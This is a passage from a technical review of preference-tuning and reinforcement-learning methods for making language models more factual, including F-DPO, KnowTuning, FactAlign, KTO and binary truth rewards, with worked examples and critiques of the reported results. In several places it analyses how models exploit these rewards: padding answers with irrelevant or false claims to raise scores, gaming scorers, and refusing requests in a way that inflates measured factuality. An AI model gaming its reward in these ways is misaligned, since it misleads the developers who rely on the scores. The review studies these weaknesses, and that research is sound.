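Here the checks added 5.5 and 7.6 points when the model trained on its own answers, but almost nothing when it trained on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, where a judge grades general conversation out of 10, the combined score raised the result from 6.0 to 6.1 with the model's own answers and lowered it from 6.0 to 5.8 with UltraFeedback.

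Training on a single ranking of the model's own answers improved both accuracy and compliance without making the answers less helpful according to a general judge. But Peng and colleagues never ran DPO with only one of the two checks, so the gains could come from either check or from both. They also report no answer lengths, and neither factuality test counts the true and false claims in a long answer.

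### Correcting an existing ranking

With a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for false claims. Chaduvula and colleagues prevent this with F-DPO, which takes existing preference pairs and gives truth strict priority. The original preference counts only when both answers have the same factuality label.

GPT-4o-mini labels each answer $h = 0$ (factual) or $h = 1$ (hallucinated). Suppose an annotator preferred a lively answer that names Sydney as the capital of Australia to the single word "Canberra". The preferred answer has label 1 and the rejected one label 0, so F-DPO swaps them. After all the swaps, the difference $\Delta h = h_l - h_w$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated, and 0 if the labels are equal. The loss is

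$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

where $m$ is the bracket from the DPO loss. Pairs with equal labels get the ordinary DPO loss. For the others, the model must move the answers apart by an extra margin $\lambda$, which Chaduvula and colleagues set to 100.

That margin is very large. A pair's influence on training is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta(m - \lambda\Delta h))$, and with $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier examples, it changes like this:

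| $m$ | Influence without the margin | Influence with $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

At the start of training, the margin only doubles a pair's influence. Its main effect comes later, when the pair keeps almost full influence long after an ordinary pair's has faded. A pair's influence cannot exceed 1, which may be why Chaduvula and colleagues found diminishing returns above 100. The margin also allows the model to drift much further from its starting point.

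The training set has 45,000 pairs, some of which include synthetic answers where a language model inserted errors. In 20,000 pairs only the preferred answer is factual, in 15,000 both are, and in 10,000 neither is. In the last group, DPO still trains the model toward whichever inaccurate answer the original data favored.

Each answer gets a single binary label, so an answer with one error in twenty claims is labeled the same as one with nineteen. This could favor short answers. If each claim is independently 95% likely to be true, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 60% of the time, but one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. The labeling prompt also tells GPT-4o-mini to mark vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated, which favors longer answers. Chaduvula and colleagues did not report length, so it is unclear which effect was stronger. They describe the tuned answers as more concise,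 but their evidence is lower word overlap with reference answers.

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers to held-out prompts separately for factuality and helpfulness, each from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of answers with a factuality grade below 5.

| | Hallucination rate: base / DPO / F-DPO | Helpfulness: base / DPO / F-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% / 8.0% / 0.8% | 7.90 / 8.13 / 8.43 |
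| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% / 30.2% / 8.4% | 4.76 / 5.92 / 7.07 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% / 23.8% / 8.2% | 7.21 / 7.33 / 8.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% / 29.0% / 15.4% | 5.57 / 6.36 / 7.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% / 40.0% / 30.0% | 4.51 / 5.02 / 6.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% / 9.2% / 6.8% | 7.30 / 7.34 / 7.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% / 14.2% / 11.6% | 6.79 / 6.98 / 7.23 |

F-DPO had a lower hallucination rate and was more helpful than ordinary DPO on all seven models. Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate of five models, the same problem FLAME set out to solve. The paper describes F-DPO's gains as consistent across all models, but Gemma-2-2B tuned with F-DPO was still less factual than its base model.

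Swapping labels and adding the margin both helped. On Qwen2.5-14B, swapping alone cut ordinary DPO's hallucination rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, the margin alone cut it to 3.2%, and the two together cut it to 0.8%. On Gemma-2-9B, swapping alone did slightly better than the two together.

These improvements largely disappeared on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The average factuality grade changed by at most 0.16 from the base model, and the helpfulness grade by at most 0.30. Qwen3-8B, which improved most on the held-out prompts, got slightly worse on both grades, and its hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Most of the base models already scored above 8 on AlpacaEval, so they had little room to improve. Still, it is unclear how much of the gain carries over to ordinary requests.

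The factuality grades are also questionable. The same model labeled the training data and graded the results, so F-DPO could have learned that model's quirks, although the grader's scores agreed well with human ones on a sample ($r = 0.8$). Some held-out prompts also ask for help with something harmful, such as a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The model tuned with ordinary DPO complied with that request and got a factuality grade of 1, with the explanation that the answer was illegal and unethical. F-DPO refused and got a 9. At least part of the measured gain in factuality may therefore come from refusing such requests more often.

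### Rewarding completeness as well as correctness

A ranking can also reward detail directly. *KnowTuning* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) makes its preference pairs by damaging good answers. GPT-3.5 splits a reference answer from the dataset into atomic claims, and the method then creates three worse versions by deleting some claims, making claims false, or shuffling their order. The preferred answer is always a rewrite of the original, so the pairs reward complete, correct and well-ordered answers. Before DPO, the model also gets extra SFT on the claims that are hardest for it.

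The table shows claims per answer for Llama-2-7B on general questions (Dolly) and medical questions (MedQuAD). GPT-3.5 checked each claim against the reference answer.

| | Dolly: supported / unsupported | MedQuAD: supported / unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 7.77 / 1.85 | 16.11 / 1.73 |
| Ranked by helpfulness | 11.23 / 2.10 | 10.86 / 0.95 |
| Ranked by factual precision | 11.25 / 1.92 | 12.83 / 0.83 |
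| KnowTuning | 14.40 / 2.36 | 18.04 / 0.98 |

On the medical questions, both single-goal rankings reduced the number of supported claims, while KnowTuning increased it by almost two and still cut the number of errors. It was also slightly more precise than the precision-only ranking on both datasets (85.9% against 85.4%, and 94.9% against 93.9%).

KnowTuning had some advantages besides its ranking, though. Its preferred answers come from the same datasets as the reference answers in these two tests. Its rejected answers are strings of separate claims, whereas the preferred ones are rewritten prose, so DPO could learn the style instead of the content. Consistent with this, when Lyu and colleagues removed the pairs with false claims, completeness suffered almost as much as when they removed the pairs with deleted claims. GPT-4 judged the new model's answers less complete than the full model's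 on 48.5% of questions and more complete on 23.0% in the first case, compared with 50.5% and 18.5% in the second.

*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) instead scores short answers by how specific they are. Each question has several levels of correct answers. For Barack Obama's birthplace, level 1 is the hospital, level 2 is Honolulu, and level 3 is the United States. A correct answer at level $j$ scores $1/\sqrt{j}$, so these three answers score 1, 0.71 and 0.58. Declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores $-1$.

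Suppose a model is certain of the country and 75% sure of the hospital. Naming the hospital has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, so the vaguer answer is the better choice. Naming the hospital becomes worthwhile when the model is about 79% sure of it. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, but DPO uses only their order, so raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 10 would leave every DPO pair the same. Cohen and colleagues tried both methods on their smallest model, found no convincing difference, and used DPO for the rest.

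Training Llama-3.1-8B to decline some questions and then applying DPO raised its score on a test of answer specificity from 53.4 to 64.2. On TriviaQA, the share of attempted questions it got right rose from 53.5% to 70.1%, but the share of all questions it got right fell from 53.5% to 47.2%. These figures imply that the model declined about a third of the questions, which reduced wrong answers from 46.5% to about 20% of the total but also lost some right ones. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless write that accuracy and informativeness improved without a trade-off. All of the tests use short answers, so they don't show whether the method adds detail to a biography. In a sample of 200 mistakes, 13% were answers that had become much longer than the original model's, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that the model had started to treat length as a sign of informativeness.

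All of these methods fix the balance between truth and detail during training, although different users might want different balances. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) lets the user set the required share of correct facts with each request. Its training examples leave out only as much low-confidence content as needed to reach that share, so the model learns to keep the rest. The model does not always reach the required share. When that share was 100%, 23.6% of the answers contained only verified facts, compared with none from the baseline methods.

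## Mixing general preference data with a score that counts detail

*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) uses KTO, a relative of DPO that trains on single answers labeled good or bad instead of pairs of answers. FactAlign labels an answer good only if the answer contains many correct claims and not too many false ones. It mixes these examples with general preference data, so it is a form of joint tuning, like FLAME.

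### How KTO learns from single answers

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose theory of how people value gains and losses inspired it. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from the same quantity as DPO, the change $r$ in an answer's log-probability since training began. They compare it with a reference point $z_0$, which estimates how far the model has moved in general. With the default weights, the loss for one answer is

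$$L_{\text{good}} = 1-\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big), \qquad L_{\text{bad}} = 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big)$$

The method estimates $z_0$ by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averaging the changes in log-probability, and replacing a negative average with zero.

In the earlier DPO example, the preferred answer's log-probability rose by 3 and the rejected answer's fell by 4. Suppose $z_0$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The preferred answer, treated as a good example, has a loss of $1-\sigma(0.2) = 0.45$, and the rejected answer, treated as a bad example, has a loss of $1-\sigma(0.5) = 0.38$. Neither calculation uses the other answer, so the two answers could come from different prompts.

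KTO also handles wrong labels differently from DPO. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks most wrongly. KTO weights the gradient for an answer labeled good in proportion to $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, where $z = \beta(r-z_0)$. This is 0.25 at $z = 0$ but only 0.007 at $z = -5$, so an answer labeled good has little effect on training if its reward $r$ under the model is far below $z_0$. This helps if a fact-checker mislabeled the answer, but hurts if the label is right and the answer is just hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to work better on clean, consistent preferences and KTO on noisy ones.

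In the KTO paper's tests, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though its training data came from splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example. Without SFT, DPO made answers much longer, while KTO kept the average length about the same. The KTO loss itself therefore probably doesn't lengthen FactAlign's answers. *MR-Align* (2025) later applied KTO to the factuality of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

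### An answer label and a sentence label

FactAlign takes both of its labels from one fact check, in which GPT-3.5 checks each atomic claim against Wikipedia with up to two searches.

The whole answer is good if its F1 at K is above 0.75, with $K = 100$. This is the score that ranked a 20-claim answer above a more precise 10-claim one in the earlier worked example. For $S$ supported claims out of $T$, with $S$ no larger than 100, the condition is

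$$\frac{2S}{T+100} > 0.75$$

An answer with 60 claims, all true, therefore counts as bad, while an answer with 100 claims counts as good if 76 of them are true. These results depend heavily on $K$. LongFact, the 2024 benchmark that supplies FactAlign's test questions, bases its $K$ on the answer lengths that people prefer. In *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 at $K = 64$ and 66.4 at $K = 178$. With $K = 64$, an answer whose claims are all true would need only 39 of them to count as good in FactAlign.

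A sentence is good only if Wikipedia supports every claim in it. (The printed rule requires a precision above 1.0, which is impossible, but the text makes the meaning clear.) FactAlign treats each sentence as an answer to the prompt plus all the sentences before it, computes its KTO loss, and averages over the sentences. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + 2L_{\text{sentence}}$$

with $\beta = 0.1$ for answers and 0.5 for sentences, whose log-probabilities change less.

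Suppose an answer has 20 sentences with five claims each, and its 15 false claims fall in eight of the sentences. Its F1 is 0.85, so the answer loss makes all 20 sentences more probable, while the sentence loss makes the eight with false claims less probable. Mask-DPO would have left those eight out of the loss. The sentence label doesn't reward detail, and a single false claim can be enough for a sentence to fail, as it can for a whole answer under F-DPO's label. If anything, the sentence label therefore favors sentences that make few claims.

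GPT-4 Turbo writes the training questions, 30 on each of 38 topics. The model answers them, and the fact-checker labels the answers. The model then trains for one pass on these examples and on general data from UltraFeedback, whose pairs Huang and Chen split into good and bad examples. The tuned model answers new questions, and the procedure runs for three rounds. This is a compromise between training on a fixed set and online reinforcement learning. Extra passes over the same answers made the results worse, apparently because the answers no longer resembled what the model would write.

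### The recall formula in the paper

Huang and Chen print the recall term as $\min(|A|/K,\, 1)$, where $|A|$ is the number of all claims in the answer, true or false. The original LongFact definition, which Song and colleagues adopted for VeriScore, counts only supported claims. The printed version can reward a model for making things up. Take an answer with 60 claims, 58 of them true, and add 15 false ones:

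| | Original answer | With 15 false claims added |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 96.7% | 77.3% |
| F1 at 100, counting supported claims | 0.73 (bad) | 0.66 (bad) |
| F1 at 100, counting all claims | 0.74 (bad) | 0.76 (good) |

Under the printed formula, false claims raise the score until the total reaches $\sqrt{SK}$, which is about 76 claims here.

However, the published results fit the LongFact definition. Before FactAlign, Gemma-2B averaged 66.8 claims at 77.41% precision, or about 52 supported claims. Counting only supported claims gives an F1 of about 62, close to the 61.74 that Huang and Chen report, while counting all claims gives about 72. The formula is probably a misprint, but someone who rebuilt the method from the paper alone would get the wrong reward.

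Even the correct formula can reward adding claims that are probably false, as in the earlier worked example, and it does not account for relevance. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures recall against a list of facts that matter for the question, so a true but irrelevant claim does not increase recall.

### Results on three models

Huang and Chen tested Google's Gemma-2B, which they had put through SFT themselves, and two models that their developers had already aligned, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini and Meta's Llama-3 8B. They added a request for as many details and examples as possible to each LongFact question. The supported and unsupported counts below are estimates calculated by multiplying average precision by the average number of claims.

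| | F1 at 100 | Factual precision | Claims | Supported / unsupported | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, SFT only | 61.74 | 77.41% | 66.8 | 52 / 15 | 4.41 |
| Gemma-2B, FactAlign | 86.51 | 79.59% | 135.1 | 108 / 28 | 5.70 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 66.91 | 74.41% | 81.5 | 61 / 21 | 6.58 |
| Phi-3 Mini, FactAlign | 82.31 | 78.29% | 106.7 | 84 / 23 | 6.63 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79.98 | 71.89% | 121.5 | 87 / 34 | 7.38 |
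| Llama-3 8B, FactAlign | 87.32 | 78.46% | 132.6 | 104 / 29 | 7.44 |

Llama-3 has the best result of the three, with more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones. The number of claims in Gemma's answers doubled while precision barely changed, so the number of errors nearly doubled too.

When answers are short, F1 at 100 mostly measures how many claims they make. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a precision of 89.25%, the highest in the table, but it made only 52.4 claims per answer and scored 61.59, about 25 points below the tuned Gemma. Huang and Chen write that their small model outperforms GPT-3.5 Turbo on both F1 and FActScore. They are right about F1, but on FActScore's biographies GPT-3.5 Turbo had a precision of 75.8%, compared with 59.8% for the tuned Gemma.

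All the models received the request for detail, so it cannot by itself explain why the tuned ones wrote more. But because of that request, the claim counts are weak evidence of how much the models would write in reply to a plain question. The biographies are a partial check, because Huang and Chen describe the added request only for LongFact. Gemma's claims per biography rose from 27.4 to 51.7 and Llama-3's from 50.6 to 55.7, while precision rose by 2.8 points for Gemma and 7.9 for Llama-3.

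On MT-Bench's 10-point scale, Phi-3 gained 0.05 points and Llama-3 gained 0.06. These gains are too small to show that the models became more helpful, but there is no sign of harm. Gemma gained 1.29 points, but it was the only one of the three without earlier preference tuning, so general preference data alone might have produced much of that gain.

The fact-checker made some mistakes. In a sample answer about the Hague Conventions, the tuned Gemma's response contains 65 claims and gets an F1 of 78.9. The maximum for 65 claims is 78.8, so the checker must have accepted nearly all of them. Yet the answer lists a nonexistent 1998 convention on the rights of "Visigothic Migrants". It also repeats the claim that parties used one of the conventions in the Bosnian conflict, and the F1 formula does not discount repeated claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found the same weakness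 in VeriScore, which credited a FactAlign biography twice for the statement that its subject was a community leader.

That study also retested Huang and Chen's released Llama-3 model on 190 newly generated LongFact questions. Tuning raised precision from 67.5% to 73.0%, close to the original gain, but the number of claims did not rise as it had in the original paper (46.0 before, 45.2 after). The tuned model wrote about two more supported claims and three fewer unsupported ones. F1 rose by 2.7 points, compared with 7.3 in the original paper.

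A new training run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went less well. On prompts with no request for detail, the number of supported claims fell from 12.0 to 11.7 per biography and from 19.9 to 18.1 on fact-seeking instructions, and precision fell slightly on both. The run trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters, so it did not quite follow the original method.

### Where the extra claims came from

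Huang and Chen removed parts of the method one at a time, using Gemma-2B and a single round of training. The right comparison for these runs is therefore the complete method after one round, with an F1 of 77.10, and not the final 86.51. They do not report claim counts for them, but if most answers have fewer than 100 supported claims, F1 and precision together imply a rough number:

$$T \approx \frac{100\,F_1}{2P-F_1}$$

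For the SFT model this gives 66 claims, and the true average is 66.8.

| Gemma-2B | F1 at 100 | Factual precision | Claims, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 61.74 | 77.41% | 66 |
| Factuality data only | 61.33 | 65.72% | 87 |
| General data only | 68.86 | 69.93% | 97 |
| Both, without sentence labels | 73.12 | 73.27% | 100 |
| Both, with sentence labels | 77.10 | 78.44% | 97 |

General preference data alone added about 30 claims per answer and cut precision by more than seven points, a familiar effect of helpfulness rankings. Adding the factuality data brought precision back up and left the number of claims about the same. In the first round, the general data seems to have made answers longer, while the factuality data made them more accurate. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from a label that requires 100 claims.

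The detail-counting label accounts for only part of the factuality data's effect. Combined with the general data, this label raised F1 from 68.86 to 73.12, mostly through better precision. The sentence labels added another 4.0 points of F1 and 5.2 points of precision. Each result comes from a single run, so gaps of this size deserve some caution. When the 2026 reproduction scored one model twice on 64 questions, the two F1 scores differed by 1.5 points. Changing the threshold for a good answer from 0.75 to 0.65 or 0.85 lowered F1 by about three points.

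Training on factuality data alone left F1 slightly below the SFT model's and lowered precision by almost 12 points. Huang and Chen observed that the model overfitted and often repeated itself, and they conclude that the general data prevents this. In the reproduction, three rounds on Gemma-2B without general data also lowered F1, from 42.8 to 40.1, but the share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%. The answers became shorter, from 705 words to 593, and contained more claims per 100 words, with unsupported claims growing faster than supported ones. So a model trained without the general data can fail in ways other than repetition.

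After the first round, the effects of the two kinds of data are hard to separate. The second and third rounds raised F1 from 77.10 to 86.51, almost entirely through extra claims, since precision rose by only 1.2 points. Either kind of data could have driven this growth, because each round added both F1 labels on fresh answers and more general preferences. A three-round run on general data alone would show which one did, but Huang and Chen did not report one.

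Another of their experiments tests how far the effect of the factuality data carries over to new topics. They trained on questions from 19 of the 38 topics, then tested on those topics and the other 19.

| F1 at 100 | Topics in training | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 61.97 | 61.36 |
| General data only | 69.45 | 68.23 |
| General data plus factuality data | 76.49 | 72.23 |

The general data added about seven points both on the topics the factuality data covered and on new ones. The factuality data added another 7.0 points on the covered topics but only 4.0 on the new ones, so more than half of the gain on new topics came from preferences unrelated to fact-checking.

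### Trading precision against recall

Huang and Chen also changed how they labeled the factuality examples. In place of F1, some examples got their label from precision and the rest from recall. Take two invented answers and a threshold of 0.75 for both scores:

| | Precision label | Recall label |
|---|---|---|
| 40 claims, 38 supported | 95%: good | 38%: bad |
| 120 claims, 84 supported | 70%: bad | 84%: good |

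Precision labels push the model toward shorter answers, and recall labels push it toward longer ones. Huang and Chen trained models on several mixtures of the two and plotted each model's precision and recall. The model trained only on precision labels had the highest precision, the one trained only on recall labels had the highest recall, and the models trained on mixtures fell on a curve between them.

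This curve is a little surprising, because KTO does not compromise between contradictory labels as DPO does. If a share $q$ of the draws call an answer good and the rest call it bad, the average loss with $z_0$ held fixed is

$$L = q-(2q-1)\,\sigma(z)$$

For any $q$ above one half, this keeps falling as $z$ grows, so with enough training the model follows the majority label completely. The curve is probably gradual because training stops long before that point. The first update changes the answer in proportion to $2q-1$, so a small change in the mixture slightly changes how far the model moves. Longer training might make the curve more like a step.

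Developers can choose how much detail to trade for accuracy by changing the mixture, but each setting requires a new training run. The curve covers only precision and recall. Huang and Chen give no MT-Bench scores for the models on it, so readers can't tell which balance people would find most helpful.

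## Adding a helpfulness reward in online reinforcement learning

FactAlign collects new answers three times during training and uses their scores to label them good or bad, while online reinforcement learning collects new answers at every step and uses the scores directly. Chen and colleagues built such a score from factuality and helpfulness, and trained the same model with and without the helpfulness part. They also trained that model with factuality-only DPO, which makes their work the clearest later test of what a second signal adds.

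### Length-matched pairs did not keep answers helpful

The goal was to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason in writing before it answers. Existing reasoning models did badly on long factual answers. Across six test sets, QwQ-32B averaged 38.3% precision, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B, which doesn't reason first. GPT-4o, used as a judge, still preferred QwQ-32B's answers on 68.0% of the prompts, so its judgments evidently depend heavily on things other than accuracy.

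For SFT, Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 3,000 questions and kept the most accurate one. They then ran DPO on pairs of answers ranked by factuality and nearly equal in length. The win rates below are against the original Llama model, as judged by GPT-4o. All figures are averages over the six test sets.

| | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
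| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then factuality-only DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |

A lack of detail can't explain the low win rate. The SFT model made six fewer supported claims per answer than the original, yet the judge chose each about equally often. DPO then added eight supported claims per answer, and the win rate fell by 13 points. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult, human-checked questions, the DPO model made more than twice as many supported claims as the original (16.4 against 7.8) but won only 30.1% of the comparisons, its lowest win rate on the six sets.

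### A judge inside the reward

In the online version, the current model writes four answers to each question. Training makes the answers that score above the average of the four more probable and the others less probable. For an answer with $T$ claims, of which $F$ are supported, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu J$$

The first term is approximately the factual precision, the second rewards detail, and $J$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 if not. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. During training, the judge is the original Llama model, which writes its own answer to the question and then compares the two answers.

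The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also slightly rewards detail. A single true claim scores 1/2, while ten true claims score 10/11. For an answer with 20 supported claims out of 25, adding another claim raises the expected reward if the claim is more than 77% likely to be true. The detail term lowers that threshold to 76% at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 68% at $\lambda = 0.1$ (assuming a natural logarithm).

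Neither of the first two terms depends on the question. That is how the lecture on immigration law could pass as a good answer to "Who is Leon Wildes?" Suppose the lecture has 30 claims, 29 of them supported, and a real biography has 12, of which 11 are supported. These counts are invented. If the judge prefers the biography, the rewards are:

| Reward | Lecture | Biography |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 0.94 | 0.85 |
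| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Precision and judge ($\mu = 0.1$) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 1.28 | 1.19 |

The lecture is long, detailed and accurate but irrelevant, so rewarding detail only raises its score. The judge's vote can put the biography ahead, but it adds only as much as ten percentage points of precision. With one more error, the biography's precision and judge terms would total 0.87, and the lecture would again score higher.

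### Which parts of the reward mattered

Chen and colleagues trained a separate model with each version of the reward. The figures are again averages over the six test sets.

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
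| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision and detail has the highest precision and the lowest win rate. Loosely related general statements inflated its precision.

Adding the judge to the precision reward raised the win rate by 10.9 points, but reduced supported claims by one per answer and precision by 1.6 points. When the small detail reward was also present, adding the judge raised the win rate by 14.9 points, but reduced supported claims by 5.5 per answer and lowered precision by 7.4 points. Some of those lost claims were presumably padding. At the heavier detail weight, the win rate fell below 50% again even with the judge.

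Chen and colleagues chose the model trained with the precision and judge reward terms as their main model. Its detail weight is zero, so the detail term did not contribute to the 23% rise in supported claims that they report.

The helpfulness signal had a different effect here than in FLAME, where it mainly restored detail. Chen and colleagues' precision-only model was already more detailed than the original but lacked relevance. In both cases, the helpfulness signal seems to have restored what the factuality signal had damaged.

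The main online model reached 54.4%, compared with 37.8% for the DPO model, but the judge accounts for only part of this 16.6-point difference. The online model trained with precision only, which is the closest match to DPO, reached 43.5%. So 5.7 points came with the change of training method, which includes fresh answers, graded scores and more computing power, and the other 10.9 came with the judge. Chen and colleagues never built DPO pairs that took the judge's preference into account, so DPO on such pairs might also have recovered much of the loss.

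The main model's advantage over the original is also uneven. It won 65.2% of the comparisons on LongFact and 59.8% on biographies, but between 47.1% and 52.8% on the other four sets. All six sets contain only factual questions, so the win rates don't measure how well the model writes stories, advice or code.

One published example is a question about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. The original model gives the wrong founding year and lists the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The tuned model gives the right year, 1736, and names no people, but it repeats the street address and ends with a paragraph that adds nothing.

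### All-or-nothing truth with no helpfulness term

A different group, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, left helpfulness out of the reward altogether. They started from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, which their developers had already trained to reason and to follow instructions, and tried to change as little as possible. A verifier model reads the whole answer together with eight retrieved passages. The reward $r$ is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't, so a claim that the passages neither support nor contradict costs nothing. Training maximizes the average of

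$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's.

This is the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, and its best possible solution is known:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A reward of 0 or 1 multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so if the original model was twice as likely to write one passing answer as another, the trained model is too. A continuous score changes these relative odds whenever the two answers' scores differ. At $\beta = 0.001$, the value for the 8B model, an advantage of 0.01 multiplies the relative odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. No real training run gets close to this limit, but the formula suggests why a continuous score puts more pressure on small differences, including those caused by vague wording or the checker's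 mistakes.

As with F-DPO's label, a short answer is more likely to pass than a long one. Suppose 90% of the original model's answers are long and 10% are short, and that 10% of the long answers and 60% of the short ones pass. Then 40% of the passing answers are short.

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared their reward with several alternatives. They report error rates averaged over biographies and questions about other real-world topics, and the table shows these as factual precision. The 76.2% and 45.8% in the paper's introduction are error rates for biographies alone. The AlpacaEval column shows the length-controlled win rate against the benchmark's fixed opponent, not against the original model.

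| | Qwen3-8B: precision | Qwen3-8B: AlpacaEval | Qwen3-4B: precision | Qwen3-4B: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.1% | 54.7% | 33.8% | 41.7% |
| Factuality-only DPO | 46.6% | 53.0% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Online, judge only | 34.6% | 55.0% | 31.9% | 42.3% |
| Online, VeriScore | 59.4% | 42.2% | 53.1% | 38.4% |
| Online, binary truth | 62.5% | 53.9% | 62.3% | 43.0% |

The binary reward gave the highest precision on both models and barely changed the AlpacaEval score. The continuous VeriScore reward came close on precision with the larger model but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. This baseline is meant to represent the approach of Chen and colleagues, but as described it has no judge, so it corresponds to the versions of their reward that also lost helpfulness in their ablation. The table shows that the binary reward beats the continuous one when neither includes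 a helpfulness term, but it doesn't compare the binary reward with one that combines precision and a judge.

Using the judge's score as the only reward lowered precision and barely raised AlpacaEval scores. It also made the models worse at following explicit instructions such as word limits. On IFEval, which tests this, the 8B model's score fell from 87.2% to 82.2% and the 4B model's from 86.1% to 74.3%. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10.

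The DPO baseline used the same 10% limit on length differences as Chen and colleagues' pairs, yet it lost only about two points on AlpacaEval, perhaps partly because it changed the model less. Its precision rose by about 8 points rather than 23. AlpacaEval also includes many requests that don't depend on facts, and its length-controlled score corrects for shorter answers. A win rate of 37.8% is therefore not the usual result of factuality-only DPO, although both studies found some loss.

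On biographies, the binary reward cut the 8B model's claims from 30.0 to 13.6 per answer. Correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in wrong claims. On PopQA, a set of short questions, the tuned model could reply that it did not know, and did so 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all responses, while the published figures put the drop in correct answers at about 20% to 18%.

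These results depend on $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for drifting. In one test, $\beta = 0.001$ led to very short answers and a lower AlpacaEval score, while 0.003 prevented this. The 8B model trained successfully at 0.001, so the test was presumably on the 4B model, and the right value has to be found for each model. Chen, Asai and colleagues also used the general benchmarks to decide when to stop training, so helpfulness had some influence on the result even though it is not in the reward.

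They tried three other rewards to see which feature of their own reward mattered: VeriScore converted to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5, the share of claims that nothing contradicts, and a rating of the whole answer from 0 to 10. Each lowered AlpacaEval results or encouraged the model to exploit the scorer. Making the score binary is therefore not enough on its own, and neither is penalizing only contradicted claims.

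### Changing only the reward

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also used an all-or-nothing factuality reward, but without a penalty for drifting from the original model. An answer earned the reward only if a reference text supported every claim in it, with small deductions for bad formatting and thin answers. On biographies, Qwen3-4B's claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 5.2, and its correct claims from about 4.8 to 2.7. A version that also checked a summary of the model's reasoning did better, with about 6.1 correct claims, but both versions lost correct claims on LongFact. The contrast with the 8.8 and 8.6 of Chen, Asai and colleagues is consistent with the drift penalty protecting detail, although the stricter checker could also be responsible.

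Wang and colleagues then tried two ways of restoring the detail. The first gave a reward when a judge found the new answer better and more informative than the original model's, whether or not it was accurate. The number of claims hardly rose, so a helpfulness judge does not reliably add detail. They suspect that the original answers contained so many errors that the judge kept preferring the shorter new ones. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. It produced longer answers late in training, but also the lowest accuracy on all three tests of long answers. They also found that using the share of supported claims as the score gave slightly better claim-level accuracy than the binary score, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues found a clear advantage for binary scoring.

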